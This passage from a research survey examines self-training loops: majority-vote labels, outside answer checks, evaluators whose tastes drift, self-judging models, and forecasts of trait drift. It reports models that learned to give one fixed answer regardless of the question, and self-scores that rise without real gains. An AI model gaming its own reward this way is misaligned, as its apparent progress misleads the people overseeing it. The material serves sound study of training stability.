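Each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the sum to one set of weights. In batches of 64 or more, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output on its own problem. It does harm mainly if the errors from many wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

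Suppose a fraction $f$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels. Compare the majority update with the one that true labels would give, and let $R$ be the size of its sideways part, the part that points in some other direction, relative to the true update. Wilson and colleagues show that

$$R^2=f\;\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{1+(fB-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the sideways error and the true update on a single problem. $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors from different problems point in the same direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the true updates.

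With 30% wrong labels, equal sizes and $\rho_g=0.02$, $R$ is 0.22 in a batch of 256 and 0.12 in a batch of 1,024 if the errors share no direction ($\rho_e=0$), because the errors largely cancel while the true updates add up. If the errors are as well aligned as the true updates, $R$ is 0.35 and 0.32 at those batch sizes, and no batch size brings it below 0.30.

Wilson and colleagues measured these directions on five models. Majority errors were about as unrelated to each other as updates from random rewards. After correction for sampling noise, the average majority update pointed in the same direction as the average true one, within the margin of error. They also corrupted the true labels. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random did not change the expected direction. Flipping the same share according to response length reduced the update's cosine with the true direction from 1 to 0.29 (1 means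 the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Flipping 31% this way made the update point slightly away from the true one.

Sharing weights can therefore help correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes and tested it on 134 hard problems outside its training run. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of them at the start, and after 20 steps it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Similarly, when He and colleagues trained a model on single problems with mostly wrong rewards, it began to solve two others, though it had also learned to solve both when trained on them directly.

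The comparison of directions leaves out problems on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, 92 of 256 in the main batch. This matters because when all the answers are wrong, true labels produce no update, but the majority reward still strengthens the most common mistake. Ordinary majority training includes those updates.

Even with matching directions, 20 steps of training raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority rewards, compared with 84.5% with true rewards. Errors from successive steps were also slightly aligned, so they accumulated a little faster than independent errors would. The labels had to come from the current model, because labels from the frozen starting model were nearly as accurate but reproduced much less of the update from true rewards.

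In all these accounts, training on one problem strengthens whichever answer takes the lead, and nothing in the vote itself identifies the correct answer. The accounts differ on the effect of training across problems. Wilson and colleagues show that other problems can help for at least 20 steps, and He and colleagues show that this help eventually fails on large training sets. The slow accumulation of shared errors could connect the two findings, but neither paper follows a run from the matching updates to the collapse.

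### What a little outside checking changed

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that wrong labels cause the later collapse. In their runs, the accuracy of the majority labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped. When they excluded wrongly labeled problems from each update, training stayed stable.

Finding all the wrong labels would require a full answer key, so they tried obtaining true answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests.

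| Source of labels | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority votes | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Votes, plus true answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Trusted votes, plus true answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Checking answers at random made almost no difference. The successful method trains two small classifiers on the true answers it has already obtained. One estimates which majority labels are reliable, and the method keeps those for training. The other estimates which of the remaining problems would change the update most if their true answers were known. The method obtains true answers for those problems and discards the rest.

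Discarding doubtful labels seems to matter as much as obtaining true ones. When Wang and colleagues used perfect knowledge to correct the most damaging labels but kept all the other majority labels, the 8B model reached only 39.5%. Training on the random 20% of true answers alone also worked better than adding majority labels for the other 80%. The method has to learn which majority labels to trust from the true answers it obtains. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field lacks a formal framework for predicting when such labels are reliable.

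An outside check can also be automatic. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers before the vote, so that a popular wrong answer doesn't have to win. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers this check approved were right. Giving approved answers extra weight still beat plain majority training in all 15 combinations of model and test, but excluding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

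*JURY-RL* (2026) gives the vote a smaller role. The majority answer earns a reward only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. Otherwise, training ignores the majority and uses a fallback reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, against 35.56 when trained with true answers. Lean's rules do not change as the model trains, so they serve as an anchor, but the system must first translate each answer into a formal statement, and that translation can be wrong. About 15% of the answers the system approved were incorrect.

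## An evaluator whose preferences drift towards what it sees

Unlike a proof checker, which applies the same rules in every round, people who see a model's outputs every day may come to prefer them. If their choices supply the next training data, the model and its evaluators change together. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) works out where such a loop settles. The paper cites evidence that biased AI writing assistants shift their users' opinions, although the users in its own experiments are simulated.

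### Two coupled updates

In each round, users see pools of $K$ outputs from the current model and pick one from each pool. The developers mix these picks with reference data, a fixed set of real examples, and train the next model on the mixture. If $p_t(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ in round $t$, the next model is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)+\eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x).$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from users' picks, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution of the reference data, and $H_t(x)$ is the factor by which selection raises or lowers the share of $x$. For large pools,

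$$H_t(x)=\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_t}\big[e^{\tau r_t(y)}\big]},\qquad r_t(x)=\langle w_t,\varphi(x)\rangle .$$

The unit vector $\varphi(x)$ describes the features of an output $x$, such as its style or subject, and the vector $w_t$ describes the users' tastes in those features. Their inner product $r_t(x)$ is the reward, which lies between −1 and 1. The sharpness $\tau$ sets how strongly rewards affect choices. An output with reward 1 has 148 times the selection factor of an output with reward 0 when $\tau=5$, but only 1.1 times when $\tau=0.1$.

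After each round, tastes move towards the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

The rate $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL penalty) is 0 if the evaluator's preferences never change and 1 if they immediately match the latest outputs. Both updates assume that the model reproduces its training mixture exactly.

### How an early advantage locks in

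Without reference data ($\eta=1$), the model is at rest only if every output it produces has the same reward. It can meet this condition by always producing the same output, for users whose tastes match that output. Wei and colleagues point out that this works for any output, so a loop with a thousand possible outputs has at least a thousand resting points.

For example, suppose a model writes in a plain style 55% of the time and an ornate style 45% of the time. The two styles share no features, users' tastes start with the same 55/45 split, and $\tau=2$. The table compares fixed tastes with tastes that drift at $\beta=0.5$, and then adds reference data split evenly between the styles.

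| Round | Plain share, fixed tastes | Plain share, drifting tastes | Drifting tastes, 60% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 64.6% | 66.8% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 87.6% | 52.5% |
| 6 | 80.2% | 99.0% | 51.9% |

Drift speeds up the plain style's takeover, because users like the style more as its share grows. Drift can also cause a takeover when users have no initial preference. In that case, the plain share would stay at 55% if tastes were fixed, but would rise to 100% if they drifted. If the ornate style had started at 55%, it would have taken over instead.

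Wei and colleagues prove that such a lock-in happens when one output starts with a large enough lead and users already like it. For ten classes with no shared features and large pools, their conservative guarantee covers only a class that starts with more than 87.5% of the outputs. The guarantee also fails if two outputs have identical features, because users then have no reason to prefer either and any split between them is a resting point.

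### The condition for a single resting point

Reference data can remove this dependence on the start. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the users' tastes converge together to one resting point, from any start, if

$$\eta\,(L_p+2L_w)<1,\qquad L_p=2e^{2\tau}\big(2+e^{2\tau}\big),\qquad L_w=2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

$L_p$ bounds how far the distribution of picks can shift when the model's distribution shifts by one unit, and $L_w$ bounds how far it can shift when tastes shift by one unit. The 2 appears because a one-unit shift in the model's distribution can move its average features by up to two units. The speed of drift, $\beta$, does not appear because tastes equal the average features of the outputs at any resting point, regardless of $\beta$. It does affect how long the loop takes to settle.

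At $\tau=0.1$, $L_p$ is 7.87 and $L_w$ is 0.30, so the condition allows $\eta$ up to about 0.12. At $\tau=5$, the value in the paper's main experiments, $L_p$ is about a billion and $L_w$ about five billion, so the condition allows $\eta$ only up to about $10^{-10}$. Taken literally, this limits developers to about one picked output for every ten billion reference examples. Yet in the experiments, runs with $\eta=0.1$ stayed close to an even mix of classes.

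There is no contradiction, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Whenever it holds, there is one resting point. When it fails, there may be one or several, and the theorem does not apply. The proof combines worst cases that need not occur together, and the gap is visible even at $\tau=0$. Users then pick at random, so the distance to the reference mix shrinks by a factor of $\eta$ each round, and the loop converges for every $\eta$ below 1. The condition still requires $\eta$ below 1/6. (The steps of the proof support values of $L_p$ and $L_w$ half as large as those stated, which would double each limit.)

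One can calculate where a second resting point actually appears in a simple case with ten classes that share no features, an even reference mix and large pools. At rest, each class's reward equals its share, so the two updates reduce to one equation for the share of a leading class. The last column below comes from solving that equation, which the paper does not do.

| Sharpness $\tau$ | One resting point guaranteed for $\eta$ below | Second resting point appears at $\eta$ of about |
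|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.43 |

At $\tau=5$ and $\eta=0.5$, the even mix is stable, but so are ten lopsided mixes in which one class makes up 50% of the outputs. Above $\eta=0.67$, the even mix is unstable.

These extra resting points exist only because the evaluator's preferences drift. If the preferences are fixed, Wei and colleagues' formula for large pools has exactly one solution for every $\eta$ below 1, provided the reference data include every class. That solution may be lopsided, but it doesn't depend on the model's starting point.

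### Experiments with images and text

Wei and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of 20 rounds, an image model generated 10,000 pictures, a simulated user population selected among them, and the model trained on 5,000 pictures. A separate classifier supplied the features.

When training used no reference data and users initially liked airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95%. When they initially liked cats, the model shifted to cats instead. The share of airplanes settled around 50% when half the training data came from the reference set, and stayed below that at $\eta=0.2$. With 90% reference data, both starting preferences led to a nearly even mix.

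The last result is weaker evidence for a single resting point than it seems. If 90% of the training data is an even mix, each class makes up between 9% and 19% of the total whatever users select. The runs also mostly test a loop with nearly fixed users, because at $\beta=0.01$ tastes move at most 18% of the way towards the current outputs in 20 rounds. The airplane and cat populations therefore still had very different tastes when the runs ended.

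A run with $\beta=0.3$ and no reference data is more informative about drift. Tastes first moved towards the model's mixed output, which weakened the preference for airplanes and slowed their spread. As airplanes became more common, tastes moved back towards them and the takeover resumed. Fast drift can therefore delay lock-in when users start with a much stronger preference than the model's outputs reflect. In the two-style example, it sped lock-in up.

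The same pattern appeared less neatly in other models. A second type of image model produced about 59% airplanes after ten rounds in each of three runs. GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, wrote sports stories more than 90% of the time after ten rounds with users who liked sports. But GPT-2 produced an uneven mix of topics even when trained only on evenly mixed reference data, so the assumption that a model reproduces its training mixture was clearly wrong for it.

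### Choosing the reference data

If reference data largely determines where the loop settles, developers can choose that data to keep certain outputs available. A class with share $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the reference data makes up at least $(1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the training data. Wei and colleagues use this lower bound to find the cheapest reference mix that protects chosen classes. Because the bound applies in every round, it holds even if the loop has more than one resting point.

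In the test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to keep a share of at least 8%, and pictures of them cost 25 to 30 times as much as pictures of airplanes or cars. The calculation gave $\eta=0.67$, with each of these four protected classes making up 24.3% of the reference data and cars the remaining 2.6%.

| Reference mix | $\eta$ | Cost per round | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
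| Even | 0.50 | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Even | 0.20 | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| Designed | 0.67 | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The designed mix met all four targets for a third less than the even mix that also met them. With GPT-2, a similar design brought world news to 14.0%, just short of its 15% target, even after the researchers raised the target in the calculation to 40% to allow for the model's errors.

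The image mix also shows how gaps in the reference data carry over to the resting point, since the method protects only the classes its designers include. The mix contains no birds, cats, deer or dogs. Under the update equation, a class missing from the reference data survives only if selection multiplies its share by $1/\eta$, about 1.5, in every round. Users who like airplanes would not favor birds that strongly, so birds should eventually disappear.

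A loop can also amplify a fault in the reference data. In the example with two styles, suppose an even split would be best but 80% of the reference texts are plain. With the same 60% share of reference data, the loop settles at 87% plain from every start. As with the badly placed anchor in the one-number loop, the outcome is predictable but not good. Developers who reach the same mix from several starts therefore learn nothing about whether the reference data are right.

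### Two groups with fixed tastes

*The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) keeps preferences fixed but has two groups select outputs in turn. The Owner, who develops the model, chooses which outputs to train it on. The Public then chooses which of the new model's outputs to share, and these join the data for later rounds. Synthetic data eventually outnumber the original data, so the original data do not anchor training permanently.

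The paper distinguishes three cases. If both groups have the same favourite outputs, the model ends up producing only those. If their favourites partly overlap, only the shared ones remain. If there is no overlap, only the Owner's favourites remain, and the Public decides only which ones. The paper also proves that when the groups' favourites differ, no such process can at once keep what only one group likes best, give both groups equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting model.

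The Owner's advantage depends on how training uses the two selections. If the pools were large and each selection fully reshaped the model in every round, an output's weight would be multiplied by $e^{r_O}$ and then by $e^{r_P}$, where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the Owner's and the Public's rewards. The order would not matter, and the output with the highest total reward would win. An output worth 0.9 to the Owner and 1 to the Public would beat one worth 1 to the Owner and 0 to the Public.

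The experiments do not resolve the question. In one, GPT-2 wrote short texts for an Owner and a Public who wanted different lengths, and its texts settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so it is unclear whether the final length matched the Owner's preference.

Collapse is also avoidable if the group that makes each selection is chosen at random. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), by the same researchers, studies a loop in which one group's reward decides a selection with probability $q$ and the other's with probability $1-q$. Both groups' favourites survive if neither group much likes what the other prefers, and their shares end up close to $q$ and $1-q$. An output in this loop needs to please only one group, whereas it must please both when the groups select one after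 the other.

Rare favourites recover quickly under this rule. Suppose the first group's favourites have fallen to 1% of outputs and have a reward 5 points higher than everything else. When that group selects from a large pool, about 60% of its picks are favourites. If the group makes half the selections, its favourites rise from 1% to 30% of outputs in one round.

The protection from random turns may not last if tastes drift. Wei and colleagues leave open whether several groups of users who see the same model would keep their differences, but their update for such groups gives a partial answer. If two groups drift at the same rate $\beta$, the shared outputs add the same amount to both tastes, so the gap between them is multiplied by $1-\beta$ each round. Even if the rates differ, both groups' tastes equal the average features of the outputs at any resting point, so random turns no longer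 protect anything there.

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs. They prove convergence under a condition similar to but stricter than that of Perdomo and colleagues. For two models with the same constants, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ must be below 1/4 instead of 1. Even when the pair settles, adding human-selected data to one model's training can make that model less aligned with its own users, because the change also affects the other model's outputs, which the first model then trains on.

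### A measured rise in bias

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, measured drift in language models trained on their own text. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles, and each generation of the model trained on the previous generation's continuations. A classifier then labelled the model's continuations of 1,000 test articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

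| Right-leaning continuations | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on its own text | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Trained on real articles | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |

To imitate users leaving a model that serves them poorly, the researchers cut the share of left-leaning prompts from 40% to 22% on a fixed schedule. They did not measure how real users reacted. With real articles and the same schedule, the score rose by only 4 points, so most of the 15-point rise came from the model's own text.

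The schedule may have had little effect. With Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 58.0% to 74.0% under the schedule, to 74.6% with fresh prompts in constant proportions, and to 70.6% with the old prompts reused. Fresh prompts seem to have mattered more here than the departure of left-leaning users.

In a mathematics task, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed over the generations, but overall accuracy also fell, so the narrower gap was not an improvement.

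Wang and colleagues' remedy has the model write at least four continuations for each prompt, with extra ones for left-leaning prompts. It scores them for fluency and for similarity to the article's real continuation, weighting similarity three times as heavily, and trains on the best. It also includes more left-leaning examples in the training set. On the news task, this reduced bias more than the four alternatives they tried, including keeping all earlier data. The remedy works by tying the similarity score to real text that the model cannot change.

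Bias did not rise in every kind of training. When the researchers used DPO with pairs ranked only by fluency, the bias score in the loop with the schedule fell from 63.1% to 61.3% over three generations, and the text became more fluent. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

### What carries over to a self-judging model

None of these studies covers a model that grades its own answers, but the loop studied by Wei and colleagues has a similar structure, with the model's outputs as the policy and the users' tastes as the judge. Their condition can be written as $L_p+2L_w<1/\eta$, the same form as the threshold for a moving judge, $\varepsilon\beta+\kappa<\gamma$. $L_p$ measures how strongly the training data respond to the policy, $2L_w$ measures how much the judge's response changes them further, and a larger share of reference data raises the limit on the right. Lock-in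 also applies to any judge that comes to prefer what the model already produces most.

Wei and colleagues assume that an evaluator's tastes move straight towards the average output. Whether a language model's judge does this is an empirical question. When a self-judging model is updated, its grading could move towards the new answers, away from them, or in some unrelated direction. The separate judge in *J-Zero* became more accurate as the Solver trained.

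The assumption also leaves out everything else that forms people's tastes, such as books, friends and other websites, so real users probably drift less than simulated ones. A self-judging model without an anchor has no such outside influences, so if its grading does follow its answers, nothing in the loop counteracts the drift.

The users in this theory differ from a self-judging model in two other ways. They only choose among outputs, so they give no grades that training could inflate. Reference data also reach them only through the model's outputs, whereas training a self-judging model on human-written answers changes the weights that do the grading. Developers who add such answers to steady the policy therefore also retrain the judge, and the theory does not predict whether this will improve or worsen its grading.

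## Small experiments that track the judge and the model's values

In a full-sized training run, it is hard to tell whether a judge drifts towards the model's answers, because nobody knows the true quality of every answer the model could have written. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) avoids this problem by using a setting small enough for a computer to list every possible answer. Each answer is a sequence of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only $8^4=4{,}096$ possible answers, and each has a fixed true quality.

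### A world with 4,096 answers

The policy and the judge are two small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time. Before the loop starts, Sarr trains the judge until its scores partly match true quality. The policy then learns from the judge's scores, while the judge keeps learning from the policy's latest answers without access to true quality.

With so few answers, Sarr can calculate four quantities exactly. The first three are the average true quality of the policy's answers, the self-score, and the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. The fourth, judge alignment, is the rank correlation between the judge's scores and true quality. It is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

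In the baseline, true quality rose sharply in the first round and then barely changed. By the third round, the policy gave nearly all its probability to one answer. The judge's alignment fell from about 0.72 to 0.45, fastest at the start, while the self-score kept rising until the end of the run. Sarr notes that published loops of this kind tend to stop improving after three or four rounds, and suggests that this one stopped sooner because the policy can collapse almost immediately in such a small world.

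The table shows where each version of the loop ended. For most of the remedies Sarr tried several settings and reports the best.

| Judge | Average true quality | Judge alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Updated after every policy update (baseline) | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per 10 policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| The same, with occasional correction by true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
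| Average of several judges | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| Reset to its starting state every few rounds | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Continually corrected by true quality (oracle anchor) | 2.21 | 0.99 |

The oracle anchor is there for comparison, since developers who could look up true quality would not need a judge. It shows that the policy could learn to produce much better answers.

### Why freezing did not help and slowing did

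A frozen judge's alignment stays fixed, but alignment is a correlation over all 4,096 answers, and a policy in training soon concentrates on the few the judge scores highest. Suppose scores and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of about 0.72. The best of the 4,096 answers would then be about 3.6 standard deviations above average in true quality. The answer the judge scores highest would average only about 2.6, and would vary by about 0.7 from one such judge to another. So a judge can rank most answers well and still lead the policy to one clearly worse than the best. This is consistent with the gains under a frozen judge, which Sarr describes as weak and inconsistent.

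The baseline probably ended at nearly the same quality because it made almost all its progress in the first round, when pretraining was still the main influence on the judge. The later drift made the self-score useless as a sign of progress, but it did little further damage to quality because the policy had already converged on its answer.

Sarr attributes the success of slower updates to the extra time they give the policy to explore before the judge drifts. When the policy has already narrowed, the judge trains on only a few kinds of answer, and its scores for the rest become less reliable. A slower judge trains less on this narrow set, and the policy kept some variety for much longer.

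That explains why slow updates beat fast ones, but not why they beat no updates. The slow judge ended with slightly worse alignment than the frozen one, yet the policy trained with it did much better. Sarr suggests that a frozen judge cannot adapt in ways the policy may need. Alternatively, occasional small changes in the scores may move a policy away from a mediocre option it favours, as resetting the judge did in some runs. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

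In the one-number loop, updating the judge less often delays the final error without reducing it. Sarr's slow judge received only a tenth as many updates for the same amount of policy training, so some of its advantage may come from stopping before it had drifted far. A run ten times as long would test this. But a delay can also improve the result permanently, because early events determine where a collapsing loop settles.

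Chance may also explain a good part of the difference. One of the five baseline runs got stuck on much worse answers than the others. Averaging several judges prevented such failures but, according to Sarr, did not improve on a good run. If the four good baseline runs ended near the ensemble's average of 1.75, the bad run must have ended near 0.98, which would explain about half of the gap between the baseline and the slow judge.

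Correcting the slow judge added another 0.07, which is small given only five runs. Correction helped mainly when the judge was also slow. In the best version, the correction used true labels for a random 5% of outputs, about 200 if that means 5% of all possible answers. Sarr considers this method practical, unlike the oracle anchor, but both use outside information about true quality and differ mainly in how much.

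Sarr acknowledges that the experiment has no language or prompts and covers only one type of network and one size of world. It is good evidence that a drifting judge and a collapsing policy can together produce a rising self-score without any further improvement, but its ranking of the remedies is much less certain.

### Judge speed in larger experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated Sarr's experiment with language models, but several larger studies compare judges that change at different speeds. The closest parallel is *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models on majority answers to maths problems. It took the votes from a "teacher" rather than from the current model. The teacher is a copy of the model whose weights move a small fraction of the way towards the current weights at each step, starting at about 1% and shrinking to about 0.01%. The study also tested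 a teacher whose weights stayed fixed.

The table averages their results on four maths tests, for two models and two sets of training problems.

| Source of the answer labels | Qwen3 8B, MATH | Qwen3 8B, DAPO | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 58.6 | 57.9 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Frozen teacher | 58.5 | 58.5 | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| Slow teacher | 60.3 | 61.3 | 40.6 | 39.0 |
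| True answers | 60.3 | 65.0 | 39.7 | 40.7 |

The slow teacher beat both alternatives in every column, as the slow judge did in Sarr's world. It did better because its labels kept getting more accurate, while the current model's labels improved briefly and then became almost all wrong, and the frozen teacher's labels stayed about as accurate as before. The slow teacher probably gets the early gains of majority training and avoids the later collapse.

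The comparison has a flaw, though, because Zhang and colleagues also used the teacher as the reference model for the KL penalty. Freezing the teacher therefore also held the policy closer to its starting point, which may explain some of the frozen teacher's poorer results.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models that kept updating their own majority-vote labels eventually learned to ignore the question and give the same final answer every time. Training was stable when the starting model fixed the labels in advance, and these labels worked about as well as the updated ones.

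Changing the judge has clearer benefits when each update adds new information. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes RLER, a robot system that refits its reward model between rounds using the robot's latest attempts. Over two rounds, success on two real tasks rose from 64% to 84% and from 60% to 86%, 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with a fixed reward model. In a system for reasoning about driving, an AI agent rewrites the judge's grading instructions and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the policy it trained also improved. The paper recommends freezing the judge during each policy update, rescoring all stored data with that version, and updating the judge only between rounds.

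*J-Zero* follows a similar schedule, training the Solver for 15 steps and then the Judge for 8 in each round. Chu and colleagues also trained two versions of the Judge, each on only one of its two kinds of preference pair. These versions averaged 36.0 and 36.6 over all tasks, below the full system's 37.6 but above the frozen Judge's 34.5. They think the frozen Judge limited the Solver's progress because the Judge could no longer distinguish the Solver's good answers from its bad ones.

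A slow schedule can also work better for reasons unrelated to drift. Ackermann and colleagues varied how long a policy trained before they reweighted the old human-style comparisons and retrained the reward model. Waiting for 100,000 samples gave a much better final result than waiting for 10,000. They attribute this to the training algorithm, PPO, which relies on a running estimate of how much reward to expect. Each new reward model made that estimate wrong, and it took about 20,000 samples to recover, so the fast schedule replaced the reward model before the estimate was accurate again. Sarr's result could partly have a similar cause if the policy there also needed time to adjust to each new judge.

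### Following one value through the loop

Judge alignment summarises how well a judge ranks answers overall. Developers may care more about one trait, such as a model's appetite for risk, and want to know where it will end up after the training loop. *Value Dynamics*, a five-week project from a BlueDot course, measures this directly.

The project first fine-tunes two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to have an unusual trait. Some versions favour risky gambles, and others favour insecure code. In each round, the model writes six answers to each prompt. A judge compares each answer with an alternative and keeps the two it ranks highest, and the model trains on those. The project then measures the trait again on a separate set of prompts, using a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, the measure is the share of answers that choose the risky option. For code, the model answers three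 fixed questions about its own coding habits, and a frozen copy of the original model rates how insecure the answers are.

*Value Dynamics* forecasts the change from two numbers, the spread and the agreement. The spread is the standard deviation of the trait among the six answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. The agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait. It is 1 if the judge's preferences rise exactly in line with the trait, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the preferences fall exactly in line with a rise in the trait.

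The forecast is that the kept answers differ from the average answer by spread times agreement. To see why, let $v_i$ be the trait score of answer $i$, with mean $\bar v$ and spread $\sigma$, and let $z_i$ be the judge's score, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their correlation is $\rho$, the best straight-line prediction of the trait from the judge's score is $\bar v+\rho\sigma z_i$. Averaging over the kept answers gives

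$$\bar v_{\text{kept}}-\bar v\;\approx\;\rho\,\sigma\,\bar z_{\text{kept}}.$$

If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the best two of six average about one standard deviation above the mean. So $\bar z_{\text{kept}}$ is about 1 and drops out, leaving $\rho\sigma$. The factor would be about 1.3 if the judge kept only the best answer, and about 0.7 if it kept three. Animal breeders use the same reasoning to predict how selective breeding will change a herd.

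Here is one round for one prompt, with invented numbers. The model gives six answers about its coding habits, and the judge awards each 1 to 6 points.

| Insecurity of the answer | Judge's points | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | No |
| 0.3 | 2 | No |
| 0.4 | 4 | No |
| 0.6 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 6 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 3 | No |

The six answers average 0.50, with a spread of 0.24. This judge gives high scores to insecure answers but not to the most extreme one, so the agreement is 0.68. The forecast shift is 0.24 × 0.68, or 0.16. The two kept answers average 0.65, so the actual shift is 0.15. If training moves the model all the way to the kept answers, the trait will measure 0.65 at the start of the next round.

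### How good the forecasts were

Training moved the models roughly to the kept answers. Over 340 rounds, predicting that the next measurement would equal the average of the kept answers gave a mean error of 0.081, compared with 0.128 for predicting no change. In the 367 rounds with recorded judge scores, spread times agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the rest. This result is partly a check on the algebra, because the same scores determine both the agreement and which answers the judge keeps.

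A harder test was to forecast the whole run from both numbers measured only in the first round. The mean error for the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for predicting no change. The forecast's error rose only slightly with distance, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead. Predicting no change was off by 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so most of the movement came at the start.

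One likely reason for the slowdown is that the spread shrinks as the answers become alike. If each answer is either risky or safe, and a share $p$ of them is risky, the spread is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is 0.5 when half the answers are risky, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%.

*Value Dynamics* also adds random noise to the forecast, because a few sampled answers measure the trait imperfectly, the judge's picks vary, and the trained model does not exactly match the kept average. With this noise, simulated runs resembled real ones. They changed direction 1.22 times per run, compared with 1.20 in real runs, and their final values had a standard deviation of 0.39, compared with 0.37. Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.29, so many runs must have ended near 0 or 1.

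The 80% bands contained 89% of the final values, so they were if anything a little too wide. But the project set the size of the noise from the errors it had measured in its own runs. The match therefore shows that the noise model describes these runs well, but only new runs could show that it predicts final values.

Two interventions tested whether spread and agreement drive the change. In one run, the answers had become so alike that the trait had stopped changing. Adding answers from the original model restored the spread, and the trait began to move in the direction the judge favoured. In another run, the model had become almost as risk-seeking as the scale allows. Replacing its judge with one that always preferred the safer answer set the agreement to −1, and the trait fell. Each intervention was a single experiment, so the results show that such interventions can work but not how often.

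The forecasts may not carry over to other kinds of loop. All the runs were short, and the models trained only to imitate the answers the judge kept. DPO also pushes a model away from the losing answers, so it could move the trait well past the average of the kept answers. The code measure depends on a model's description of its habits, which may not match the code it writes. The project gave its models strong, visible traits before the loop began. If none of the six answers shows a trait, its spread is zero, and the forecast would miss the trait until it appeared.

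### When the agreement itself changes

Most of the remaining error came from changes in agreement during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it judges, and training changes those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seeds, this drift raised the trait in some runs and lowered it in others. A forecast that assumes agreement stays at its initial value cannot predict this difference.

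The forecasting rule itself suggests when this will happen, although *Value Dynamics* does not work it out. If training reaches the kept average each time, then

$$v_{t+1}=v_t+\sigma(v_t)\,\rho(v_t).$$

The trait stops moving when the spread is zero, because all the answers are alike, or when the agreement is zero, because the judge favors neither more nor less of the trait. Near a point of zero agreement, each round multiplies the trait's distance from that point by $1+\sigma\rho'$, where $\sigma$ is the spread and $\rho'$ is how much the agreement changes per unit of the trait. If the spread is 0.3 and agreement falls by 0.2 whenever the trait rises by 0.1, then $\rho'=-2$ and the factor is 0.4, so different runs converge. If agreement rises by 0.2 instead, the factor is 1.6, so two runs that start slightly on either side of the point move apart, and the judge in each run increasingly favors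 the direction in which the trait is moving.

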